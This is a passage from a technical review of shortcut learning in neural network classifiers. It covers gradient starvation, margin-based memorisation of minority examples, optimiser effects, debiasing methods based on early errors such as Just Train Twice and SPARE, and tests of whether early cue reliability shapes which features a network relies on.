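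Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a collection of photographs, then trained a standard network on the result. It scored 100% on test photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They concluded that the network had not learned features such as whiskers and outlines. But brightness could have overridden features that the network had partly learned, so the scores show only that such features did not decide its answers.

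Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the theory to pairs of features in a very wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that this happens for two classes and two features of unequal strength if the features are coupled, which roughly means that the same training examples contain both. However, Şirin and colleagues point out that the paper does not explicitly show gradients shrinking from step to step.

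Their simplest demonstration used points on a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between the crescents, the network separated the classes almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate. The curved boundary did not return with longer training, several standard ways of preventing overfitting, or a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

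As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed *spectral decoupling*, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output. With a penalty weight of 0.01, an image's loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, or 97% confidence, and rises beyond that. The network's confidence on any image therefore stays below what cross-entropy alone would produce.

One test of spectral decoupling used coloured digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one part of the training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images, and one trained with the spectral decoupling penalty scored 68.4%. On coloured images with no digit, both networks followed the colour and scored 9.4%, so the shortcut remained even with the penalty. The penalty had apparently let the digit's shape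 outweigh the colour.

This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape predicted the label only 75% of the time, and colour was the more reliable cue throughout training. Even a statistically optimal classifier would have followed colour whenever the two disagreed. The researchers also used the test images to choose their settings, which they acknowledge is not possible in practice.

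The second image test used celebrity photographs, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise hair colour was right on 94.6% of test images overall but on only 40.4% of those in the worst-scoring group. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group to 83.2%, using four settings tuned separately for the two classes. Ordinary training on the same photographs later achieved much better than 40%, so part of this gain probably came from a weak baseline.

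### Learning a cue first without keeping it

Starvation is easy to confuse with a difference in learning speed, but deep linear networks show differences in speed without starvation. These networks, studied in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Training them still produces long plateaus and sudden improvements.

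Saxe and colleagues split the relation between inputs and labels into separate components. Each has a strength s, which measures how strongly one pattern in the inputs goes with one pattern in the labels. If a is the size to which the network has learned a component so far, then in a network with one hidden layer

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Starting from a size a0, the component reaches half its final size at

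t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a0 − 1)

With an initial size of a0 = 0.01, a component of strength 2 reaches half its final size after 1.32τ, and one of strength 0.5 after 3.89τ. At 2τ the strong component has reached 94% of its final size and the weak one 13%. The network learns both completely with more time, but someone who stopped training at 2τ could conclude that it had ignored the weak component.

The equation for each component doesn't involve the others, so learning the strong component doesn't slow the weak one, and deleting the strong one from the data would not speed it up. This independence follows from Saxe and colleagues' use of squared error, which keeps pulling each component towards its own target, and their assumptions of uncorrelated inputs and convenient starting weights. They found that the formula was also a good approximation for small random starting weights. A network with fewer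 hidden units than there are components is an exception, because it ends up learning only the strongest ones.

A shortcut cue and the intended feature usually appear together, so uncorrelated inputs are a poor model of shortcuts. A component can also combine several inputs. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) gives an example in which removing one input from a deep linear network temporarily kept the network from learning another. That network eventually reached the best solution, but the paper's nonlinear networks often did not recover from early disturbances, which is the phenomenon behind critical periods.

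### A proof for a nonlinear network

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that a shortcut can suppress the intended feature in a nonlinear network under ordinary training. Each example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as XOR. Neither number is informative by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

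The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Training uses the ordinary batch-by-batch method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but every batch consists of new examples. The proof divides training into phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on, the two reinforce each other.
2. The shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow by a roughly constant percentage per step, but each step adds a further fixed amount, which is smaller for XOR by a factor of about √d. With 100 inputs, that is a tenfold disadvantage. Nothing is suppressing XOR yet, but by the end of this phase the network's answers on typical examples depend entirely on the shortcut.
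3. For most of the training run, large margins on the majority examples slow the shortcut's growth. They suppress the XOR weights far more, by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the average margin grows.

The theorem covers a training run about as long as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. By the end of the run, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as d increases, so this much training is too short to learn the intended feature when the shortcut is present.

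The most important assumption is that λ falls towards zero faster than 1/log d, so exceptions become rarer as the inputs grow longer. The proof needs this assumption only for the last phase. The proof also requires a wide network, small starting weights and very large batches.

When the share of exceptions stays fixed, the suppression can end. The shortcut weights grow past the level that the data justify and then shrink, which lets the XOR weights grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, several hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps. Some units ended up detecting the shortcut and others XOR, so the network added the intended feature without fully forgetting the shortcut.

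LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate the length of the delay for a single idealised unit. It starts with the shortcut at the size where its growth stops, and with a small signal w for the intended feature. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

and overtakes the shortcut after a time of log(√(log((1 − λ)/λ))/w)/R. The factor 2λ(1 − λ) is the push per image from the table above, for example 180/1,000 at a reliability of 90%. The logarithm in R is there because a more reliable shortcut leaves the unit with a larger output weight, which speeds up learning a little. With a starting signal of 0.001, the results are:

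| Cue reliability | Growth rate R | Time until the intended feature overtakes | Steps at a learning rate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,690 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 571 | 11,400 |

Making exceptions a hundred times rarer makes the delay about thirty times longer. The starting signal matters much less. Dividing it by ten adds 6 time units to the delay at a reliability of 0.9 and 167 at 0.999.

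These times are for one unit with no noise, and the calculation ignores the intended feature's effect on the margins until shortly before that feature overtakes the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the analysis of a full network open. The calculation also assumes endless new examples, so the unit can handle the exceptions only by learning the intended feature.

### When the network memorises the exceptions

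With a fixed training set, a network can memorise its minority examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that such memorisation can make the preference for a shortcut permanent even in a linear model. In their data, one input always equalled the label. A second input, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. Another 298 inputs were random noise. The model had 1,000 training examples and could have classified them all using the first input alone.

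After 50,000 passes through the data, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was around a billionth. On test examples in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, accuracy was still below 40%. The model had memorized its minority training examples by their noise, which identified each one but did not help the model classify new examples.

Puli and colleagues trace this to a known property of cross-entropy. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights. Over time, the weights approach the proportions that maximize the smallest margin of any training example for a given overall weight size. The shortcut needs a smaller weight to produce the same margin because its values are ten times as large. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives every majority example a margin of 1, whereas the intended feature would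 need a weight of 1.

The minority examples then need a correction. Multiplying each minority example's noise by its label and adding up the results gives weights that raise the margin of every minority example in proportion to the number of noise inputs. The effect of these weights on a majority example is random and grows only with the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, the shortcut and the correction together need smaller weights than a solution that relies mainly on the intended feature. Puli and colleagues prove this when minority examples make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise inputs are numerous relative to the minority examples, and the shortcut is sufficiently amplified. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

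Unlike in starvation, the minority examples produced plenty of gradient, but the model used it to memorise them. The XOR result probably differs because LaBonte and Muthukumar's network never trains on the same example twice. Memorising noise therefore doesn't help it, and it can eventually learn to rely on the intended feature if exceptions are common enough. In Puli and colleagues' model, the push towards the intended feature disappears once the exceptions have been memorised. Real image classifiers usually train many times on the same photographs, which makes memorisation a serious possibility.

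Puli and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple rules explains what networks learn first, but not why they don't learn the better feature later. They show that their own linear example violates an assumption behind Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem, yet spectral decoupling still works on it. They think this is because spectral decoupling pushes all the margins towards the same value, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on majority examples than on minority ones. They prove that in their linear task, when examples outnumber inputs, a model with equal margins everywhere must use only the intended feature.

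Puli and colleagues tested spectral decoupling and three other losses that discourage large margins. On the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, was 70.8% with ordinary training and 75.9% to 80.5% with the four losses. On the celebrity photographs, it was 72.8% with ordinary training and 79.4% to 82.8% with the four losses. Each figure averages only two runs, and the ordinary result on the celebrity photographs varied by about nine points. That result was still far above the 40.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues had reported for ordinary training. Puli and colleagues found that the choice of learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could change the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

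Limiting the margins should help under either explanation, because it keeps some gradient flowing and removes the advantage of large-valued shortcuts. The success of these losses therefore can't show which explanation is right for photographs.

### The optimiser can change the order

The accounts so far assume some form of gradient descent, in which a strong pattern in the gradient causes a large change in the weights. Muon, a recent optimiser now popular for training language models, instead splits each layer's gradient into separate directions and rescales them to roughly equal size, so weak patterns get steps about as large as strong ones.

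In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare gradient descent with the Muon optimizer in theory and experiment. In a deep linear network, gradient descent learns components one after another, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same speed, so weaker ones finish first, and the time is proportional to √s. A component of strength 2 then takes twice as long as one of strength 0.5, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger component first.

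Whether this protects the intended feature seems to depend on how strong the shortcut is, although earlier studies had argued that it does protect it. Dragutinović and colleagues trained CNNs with each optimiser on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position always indicated the class, then tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD had the higher peak score when the pixel was faint, and Muon did when it was bright. They suggest that when the pixel is faint, the digit is the stronger feature, so SGD learns it first and learns little from the pixel, while Muon learns both together. When the pixel is bright, it is the stronger feature, and SGD favours the shortcut because it learns one feature at a time.

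An intended feature that is learned first can therefore hold back a shortcut, and changing the optimiser to weaken this effect may do harm. The peak scores come from the best point in each training run, which a developer could identify only with test images that lack the shortcut.

*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) found that Muon's advantage also depends on how freely a network can adapt to irrelevant inputs. In one of the paper's artificial tasks, three rules determined the labels of 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples, and the inputs also contained a simple shortcut and a large amount of background noise. On examples governed by the rarest rule, accuracy was 67.6% with Muon and 55.6% with SGD with momentum. Freezing the weights attached to the background inputs at their random starting values eliminated Muon's lead and raised accuracy to 84.4% with Muon and 84.9%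 with SGD with momentum.

Another of Zhang and Liu's tasks had no shortcut. With all 20 optimiser settings they tried, accuracy on the hardest examples stayed near 50%, which is chance. Freezing the weights on the irrelevant inputs raised it to about 70% for the three main optimisers, while removing those inputs only after training made no difference. Fitting noise can evidently keep a network from learning a difficult rule even when no easier cue competes, which supports Puli and colleagues' emphasis on memorisation. A network's failure to learn a feature is therefore not proof of starvation. In a third task, removing every irrelevant input still left accuracy on the hardest examples near chance, perhaps because the rule was too difficult for the network. Zhang and Liu could freeze the right weights only because they had generated the data and knew which inputs were noise.

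### When a more reliable shortcut helped

According to the calculations above, a more reliable shortcut should always delay the intended feature for longer. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, reported an exception in July 2026. They trained small transformers on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, not on images. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of training examples in which the two agreed and tested the models on 2,048 sequences in which they always disagreed. A run counted as a success if it got all of these right at any of the regular checks during training:

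| Share of examples in which the shortcut agrees | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% of runs | 0% |
| 0.7 | 7% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 77% |

The one-layer models behaved as starvation predicts. In the two-layer models, accuracy on minority examples dropped towards zero as the network learned the shortcut. In most runs it later rose to 100%, after anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes through the data.

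Chou and Hoang call their explanation *shortcut saturation*. Once the network is confident about the majority examples, their gradients nearly vanish and the minority examples dominate what it learns next. With a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the gradient factor is 0.1 for a majority example and 0.9 for a minority one, a ratio of 9. The measured ratio was 8.8 in the one-layer models and 16.8 in the two-layer ones. The same shrinking gradient causes starvation, but here it gives the minority examples more relative weight. Chou and Hoang suggest that a second layer lets the network learn the true rule while the first layer still holds the shortcut.

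The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this mechanism is only correlational. A large ratio also doesn't mean a large gradient, since the overall gradient towards the true rule is smaller at 0.9 than at 0.5. Another possible explanation is that the network learns part of the true rule by learning the shortcut. To use the shortcut, it must learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which also helps it work out whether a sum is odd. At a ratio of 0.5 the shortcut is uninformative, so the network gets no such help.

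The results of a three-class variant fit either explanation. The label was the remainder when the sum was divided by three, and the shortcut was the remainder when the first number was divided by three. Two-layer models with two heads never succeeded when the shortcut agreed with the label at the chance rate of one third. They succeeded in 90% of runs when it agreed half the time and in 93% when it agreed 15% of the time. A shortcut that agrees less often than chance still carries information about the label, and learning it still requires computing remainders.

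The benefit of depth was less consistent. In one of the four main tasks, a one-layer model did better than every two-layer model. With stronger weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 0.9 reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

A common remedy is to discard majority examples until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory implies that this would slow the learning of the shortcut, but full balance was the worst setting for most of Chou and Hoang's two-layer models. This exception may be narrow if the shortcut helped because learning it meant learning part of the true rule. A network that learns to recognise a grassy background learns little about the outline of a cow, so there is no strong reason to expect a shortcut to give the same benefit in photographs.

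## Whether being learned early marks a cue as a shortcut

If training picks up an easy shortcut first and the intended feature later, the order of learning might reveal which cue is the shortcut. Several detection methods rely on this idea, which is attractive because nobody has to record the cue on every training image. The inference has three steps:

1. A network learns shortcuts before intended features, because shortcuts are easier.
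2. The images it still misclassifies early in training are therefore probably minority examples, on which the shortcut fails.
3. Giving those images more weight will teach the network the intended feature.

According to *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024), methods that work without labels for the cue commonly use a biased network to capture the shortcut, then use that network to help train another. But even if networks learned every shortcut early, some of the cues they learn early might not be shortcuts.

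### Turning early errors into weights

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train a biased network and a main network side by side. The biased network uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This multiplies each image's ordinary gradient by p^q, so images that the network already classifies correctly count for more. The main network uses the ordinary loss, but each image has the weight

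W = L_B / (L_B + L_M)

where L_B and L_M are the biased and main networks' ordinary losses on that image.

Take 20 photographs: nine cows on grass, nine camels on sand, one cow on sand and one camel on grass. A network that uses only the background and trains with the ordinary loss stops at 90% confidence, where the 18 majority images and the two minority images pull equally hard. With q at 0.7, the minority images have only a fifth of their usual pull at that point, so confidence keeps rising and settles at about 99.9%. If the main network is still undecided between cow and camel, the weights are:

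| Biased network's confidence | Weight of a majority image | Weight of a minority image | Minority share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (ordinary loss) | 0.13 | 0.77 | 39% |
| 99.9% (q = 0.7) | 0.001 | 0.91 | 99% |

At 39%, the background still agrees with the label on most of the weighted data. At 99%, it nearly always disagrees, so the main network could learn the reverse rule, that sand indicates a cow. In practice, the two networks train together and the weights keep changing.

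The exaggeration is essential. On coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time, Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on test images in which colour was uninformative. Ordinary training scored 50.3% and the full method 74.0%, but the method scored only 49.9% when the biased network was trained with an ordinary loss. That network had also partly learned the digits, so its errors were a poor guide. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) likewise notes that the success of such methods depends on how strongly the biased network captures the shortcut.

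*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler procedure. It trains an ordinary network for a limited time, collects the training images that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on a set that repeats those images many times. In the example, including each of the two minority photographs nine times would balance the 18 majority ones.

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) introduces SPARE, a method that uses the network's outputs instead of its errors. Within each class, SPARE clusters the images by these outputs after the first few passes through the data, then draws images from small clusters more often. The nine cows on grass would form one cluster and the cow on sand another.

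Yang and colleagues prove that shortcuts can be detected early in training in a wide network with one hidden layer, whose output is at first almost a linear function of the input. A cue's early contribution grows with its squared strength multiplied by the difference between the numbers of images in the two classes that contain it. With 1,000 images per class and a shortcut that is 95% reliable, this difference is 950 − 50 = 900 for the shortcut and 1,000 for the intended feature. If the two are equally strong, the intended feature contributes slightly more. If the shortcut is twice as strong, it contributes 3.6 times as much. The proof therefore supports early detection only for strong shortcuts.

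Yang and colleagues also compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, taking some of the figures from earlier benchmarks:

| | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs | Coloured digits | Cars with two shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 47.7% | 0.0% | 28.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 91.6% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 76.9% |
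| Group DRO, which needs every image's group | 89.9% | 88.9% | 78.5% | 75.2% |

### What the early errors contain

These gains do not show that the early errors were mostly minority examples. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of Waterbirds, the errors their method collected included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group that ordinary training handles worst, but that group made up only 19.1% of the errors. Waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training set, even though the background correctly predicts their label.

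Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. A network that has learned little else makes fewer mistakes if it favours the more common answer, landbird, so it misclassifies many waterbirds whatever the background. The same effect appears in the celebrity photographs. Relying on sex to predict hair colour would classify blonde women correctly and other women incorrectly, yet blonde women were 5.4 times overrepresented among the errors and other women were almost absent. Early errors thus include images that are rare but otherwise ordinary. Removing the waterbirds on water from the repeated images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit came from correcting an imbalance between classes.

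Difficulty, like rarity, can slow learning even when no shortcut is involved. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that networks can do worse on some groups than on others because those groups are harder for them, even when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcut.

The methods also depend on people who already suspect the cue. Liu and colleagues chose their settings, including when to stop the first network, with a validation set that recorded the background of every bird. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5% for Just Train Twice and 44.1% for Learning from Failure, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training in their experiments. As few as 119 labelled validation images were enough to avoid this, but someone has to know which cue to label. What counts as "early" also varies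 between methods. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice worked best when the first network stopped after 40 to 60 passes through the data, whereas SPARE clustered the outputs after two.

### Wrong labels and competing shortcuts

Mislabelled images are a serious problem, because networks tend to learn them late too. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of 10,000 photographs of cows and camels, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random. A network that classifies by background will disagree with the label on 475 correctly labelled images where the background doesn't match the animal (the minority) and 475 mislabelled images where it does. The label matches the animal in only half of these 950 errors, so giving them more weight discourages the network from using the background without helping it learn to recognise the animal. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) therefore tries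 to emphasise minority examples while discarding wrong labels, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses the same two problems together.

When there are two shortcuts, the choice of stopping time can determine which one the method corrects. Yang and colleagues tested this on photographs of cars whose labels were correlated with both the background and a nearby object. The figures are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues were misleading:

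| | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, errors after one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, errors after two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| SPARE, clusters after two passes | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.9 |

One more pass through the training data made Just Train Twice better at handling misleading objects but much worse with misleading backgrounds. Yang and colleagues explain that the method finds too few minority examples and has to weight them heavily, which strengthens any other correlation in those few images.

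Even if every minority example were correctly identified, giving those examples extra weight would not guarantee that a network learns the intended feature. Repeating one photograph of a cow on sand nine times adds no new examples, and the network can memorise that photograph. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes a similar objection to upweighting, and adds that each further shortcut divides the data into smaller groups.

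### Using depth instead of errors

A perfectly reliable shortcut leaves no minority examples to find. Learning from Failure explicitly assumes that some exist, and any errors that Just Train Twice collected would not come from the shortcut failing. Minority examples are also harder to detect when they are merely rare. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) selected probable minority examples from a set of altered photographs. When minority examples made up 5% of the data, 97% of the selections were correct, but when they made up 0.5%, only 46% were.

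Murali, Puli and colleagues (*Beyond Distribution Shift*, 2023) use a signal that does not require errors. At each layer of a network, they classify an image by a vote among the training images whose outputs at that layer are most similar to its own. The image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer after which the vote no longer changes. Early layers tend to learn easy cues and settle early in training, so a cluster of images with very low prediction depth after one or two passes through the training data suggests that the network has found an easy cue.

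They tested how difficulty matters by joining two pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One half showed a coat or a dress, which the network was meant to tell apart (mean depth 3.9). When the other half showed an aeroplane or a car (depth 6.8), the network scored 99.0% with that half blanked out. When the other half showed a 0 or a 1 (depth 2.2), the network scored 50.8% on the same test, which is chance level. A perfectly reliable shortcut therefore did no harm when it was harder to learn than the intended feature.

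The intended feature can also be the easy one to learn. Nam and colleagues reversed their coloured-digit task, making colour the label and the digit the correlated cue. Accuracy was 99.97%, and the losses on majority and minority examples were almost indistinguishable throughout training. Methods based on errors would have little to correct here. Prediction depth could wrongly flag a shortcut, because the network would correctly use an easy cue in its early layers.

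When the cues are perfectly reliable, nothing in the training run can show whether a network has learned a shortcut or the intended cue. Suppose each picture joins a digit to a vehicle, and the network learns only the digits. It has taken a shortcut if the task is to recognise vehicles and has succeeded if the task is to recognise digits, but its training is identical in both cases.

Murali and colleagues also applied prediction depth to pneumothorax. After one pass through a large set of chest X-rays, one group of images had settled at layer 4 of a 121-layer network and another at layer 40, and both groups stayed about the same size for the rest of training. The trained network's AUC was 0.94 when the patients with pneumothorax had chest drains and 0.74 when they did not. Both comparisons used the same healthy patients, so differences between healthy groups cannot explain the gap.

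The researchers treat an early peak only as grounds for suspicion, particularly when the task is hard. They knew from outside the training run that radiologists find pneumothorax hard to detect. To identify the cue, they used heat maps of the image regions that influenced the network. These maps highlighted drains and irrelevant marks. However, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that such tools could detect a visible cue the user already knew about, such as a text tag, but could not conclusively detect reliance on an unknown one.

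### When the two features are learned together

The methods work best when the network learns the shortcut and the intended feature in separate phases. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested when this happens, using strings of +1s and −1s in which they could set the complexity of both the shortcut and the intended feature. The shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time.

When the shortcut and the intended feature were both parity rules, which depend on whether a count is odd or even, the model learned them in separate phases. The starting gradient for a parity rule shrinks exponentially with the number of positions it involves, so a four-position shortcut had a large lead over a ten-position intended feature. Just Train Twice and SPARE both identified the minority examples well in this kind of task.

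A staircase rule adds up the first position, the product of the first two positions, the product of the first three, and so on, and the label is the sign of the total. Unlike in a parity rule, the first position alone gives some information about the label, and learning each term helps the network learn the next. The network therefore made progress on the shortcut and the intended feature at the same time, even though the first had seven terms and the second had 14. Qiu and colleagues argue that learning from real images is more like learning staircase rules than parity rules.

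Each detection method's score was the number of minority examples it correctly flagged divided by the number of images that were flagged, in the minority, or both. If there are 100 minority examples and a method flags 100 images, 60 of them correctly, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. On the staircase task and on a harder set of joined pictures, the best score stayed below 0.5, and giving the flagged images more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy. The usual benchmarks have shortcuts much simpler than their intended features, so success on them is weak evidence that a method will work in harder cases.

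A shortcut can still do harm when the phases overlap. Qiu and colleagues found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature considerably slowed learning of that feature. Such a shortcut would be hard to detect from early errors.

Pretraining further weakens the link between early errors and early learning. Qiu and colleagues note that a probe can often recover the intended feature from a pretrained network before the network trains on the new task. Waterbirds results usually come from networks pretrained on ImageNet. If such a network misclassifies waterbirds on land after one pass through the training data, the errors indicate which cue it relies on at that point, but not which cue it learned first.

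### How the methods compare now

Researchers still use Just Train Twice as a baseline, but many recent comparisons are weak tests of it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports that a newer method beat Just Train Twice on four image and text benchmarks. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) also includes it, but copies baseline results from the original papers where possible. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reran the method and found that its success depended on which groups the developer used to select the final model.

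That dependence matters most when minority examples are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods with few minority examples in both the training and validation sets, and found that choosing settings became unreliable. They did not test Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure, but both need the same kind of tuning. They also cite independent benchmarks in which ordinary training sometimes did as well as the leading correction methods.

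### From an early cue to a shortcut

Early learning is good evidence that a cue is available to a given network from a given starting point, and that it predicts the training labels well enough to be useful. Whether the cue is a shortcut depends on the task and on when the cue will stop matching the label. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a fixed dataset does not allow the interventions that would reveal what causes what. A correlation can be dependable even without a direct causal link. For example, the tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the moon, so one could go on predicting the other although neither causes the other.

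To call an early cue a shortcut, a developer has to identify it, change it while leaving the intended feature alone, and check whether the network's predictions change with it. The developer also needs a reason to expect the cue to stop predicting the label reliably when the classifier is in use.

Yang and colleagues tried SPARE on a nine-class subset of ImageNet that had no known shortcuts. Based on the first eight training passes, SPARE split the insect images into two groups, one of which the researchers saw was full of green leaves. They then labelled the backgrounds of insects and frogs by hand. An ordinary network scored 96.0% overall but only 80.8% on the minority group of frogs. SPARE raised that figure to 92.3%, but both percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 frogs, in which case the gain was three images.

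## Early cue reliability: the hypothesis and its direct tests

Conditions early in training might influence which cue a network ends up using, even though the shortcut can't be identified from the order in which the network learns its cues. In June 2026, Park and colleagues proposed that a classifier's use of a shortcut depends on *early cue precision*, which is how reliably a low-level cue predicts the label while the decision rule is forming. Under this hypothesis, a network will base its rule on a texture that always matches the label during that period, but it will have to learn something about the object if the texture is just as visible and matches the label only by chance.

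One of Park and colleagues' experiments suggests that pairing textures with labels at random for only the first few epochs (passes through the training images) would not work, and most of their other experiments do not test timing. If the opening phase alone mattered, the idea would be easy to apply, because a developer could train as usual afterwards on whatever photographs were available.

### When reliability could matter

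An experiment on early reliability may support any of three claims. The *early reading* is that a cue's reliability in the opening phase has a lasting effect, even when all later training is identical. The *total reading* is that only the cue's average reliability over the whole run matters, regardless of image order. The *end reading* is that the network relies on whichever cue predicted the label in its most recent training images.

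Suppose training has two halves, and in each half the texture either always matches the label ("reliable") or matches it at chance ("random"). The three readings predict different conflict accuracies:

| First half | Second half | Early reading | Total reading | End reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | High | High | High |
| Random | Reliable | High | Middling | Low |
| Reliable | Random | Low | Middling | High |
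| Reliable | Reliable | Low | Low | Low |

Comparing training only on random textures with training only on reliable ones gives no information about timing, because all three readings predict the same result. A researcher could instead start one group on random textures and another on reliable ones, then finish both on reliable ones. A lasting difference would rule out the end reading but fit both the early and the total reading. Only a comparison of random-then-reliable with reliable-then-random training separates all three. Each reading could also be partly true.

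### Shapes and digits

Park and colleagues' first study used artificial images that combined a shape with a texture. After ordinary training, networks scored 89.4% on matched images and 5.6% on conflict images. Networks trained first on images with random textures scored 87.7% on matched images, 1.7 points lower, and 81.2% on conflict images, 75.6 points higher.

This is the most favourable result for the hypothesis, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the early phase. Starting with random textures lowers texture's reliability both at the start and on average over the run. The networks were also trained on many more images in which texture and shape disagreed, and those images might have helped just as much later in training.

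The second study trained networks on handwritten digits in a sequence of phases. Networks that began with highly reliable textures again scored well on matched images and often failed when the texture was misleading or missing. Networks that began with less reliable textures did better when the texture was misleading. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the shape study's, because changing the texture's reliability in the first phase also changes its overall reliability across training.

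### Probes on fixed representations

In the third study, Park and colleagues fitted probes to ten fixed representations of the digit images. Average conflict accuracy was 58.9% when the texture matched the digit at the chance rate of p = 0.10, compared with 0.5% when it always matched.

Several checks gave the same ordering. Park and colleagues compressed each representation to 128 numbers and measured conflict accuracies of 55.1% at p = 0.10, 37.5% at p = 0.75 and 0.5% at p = 1. Most of the drop came between 0.75 and 1, a step that nearly doubles the information the texture carries about the label. Changing the strength of the penalty on large probe weights did not change the ordering. In a version with four classes, the researchers removed colour from the textures, in case the probes were using colour instead of pattern. Conflict accuracy still fell, from 81.4% when the texture matched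 the label at chance to 2.6% when it always matched.

The benefit of unreliable textures varied between representations, and the best predictor of that benefit was how well a linear probe could identify the digit's shape. Texture was easy to identify from all of the representations. Making texture uninformative therefore helps most when the representation already contains usable information about the object.

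These experiments do not test timing, because each probe learned from images at a single reliability, so its early, total and final reliability were identical. The order of the images could hardly have mattered anyway, since a regularised linear probe has one best set of weights for a given set of images, and a solver that runs to completion will find it in any order. Park and colleagues count reliability during probe fitting as a form of early reliability, presumably because that is when the probe's own decision rule forms. They acknowledge that such tests do not show how the original training shaped the representations.

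The conflict test also resembles some probes' training data much more than others'. With ten classes and p = 0.10, 90% of the training images already carry the texture of a wrong class, so the test nearly matches the training data and 58.9% is roughly these probes' ordinary accuracy. At p = 0.75, only 25% of the training images are conflict images, and at p = 1 none are. The 58-point gap therefore partly reflects how many conflict images each probe was trained on.

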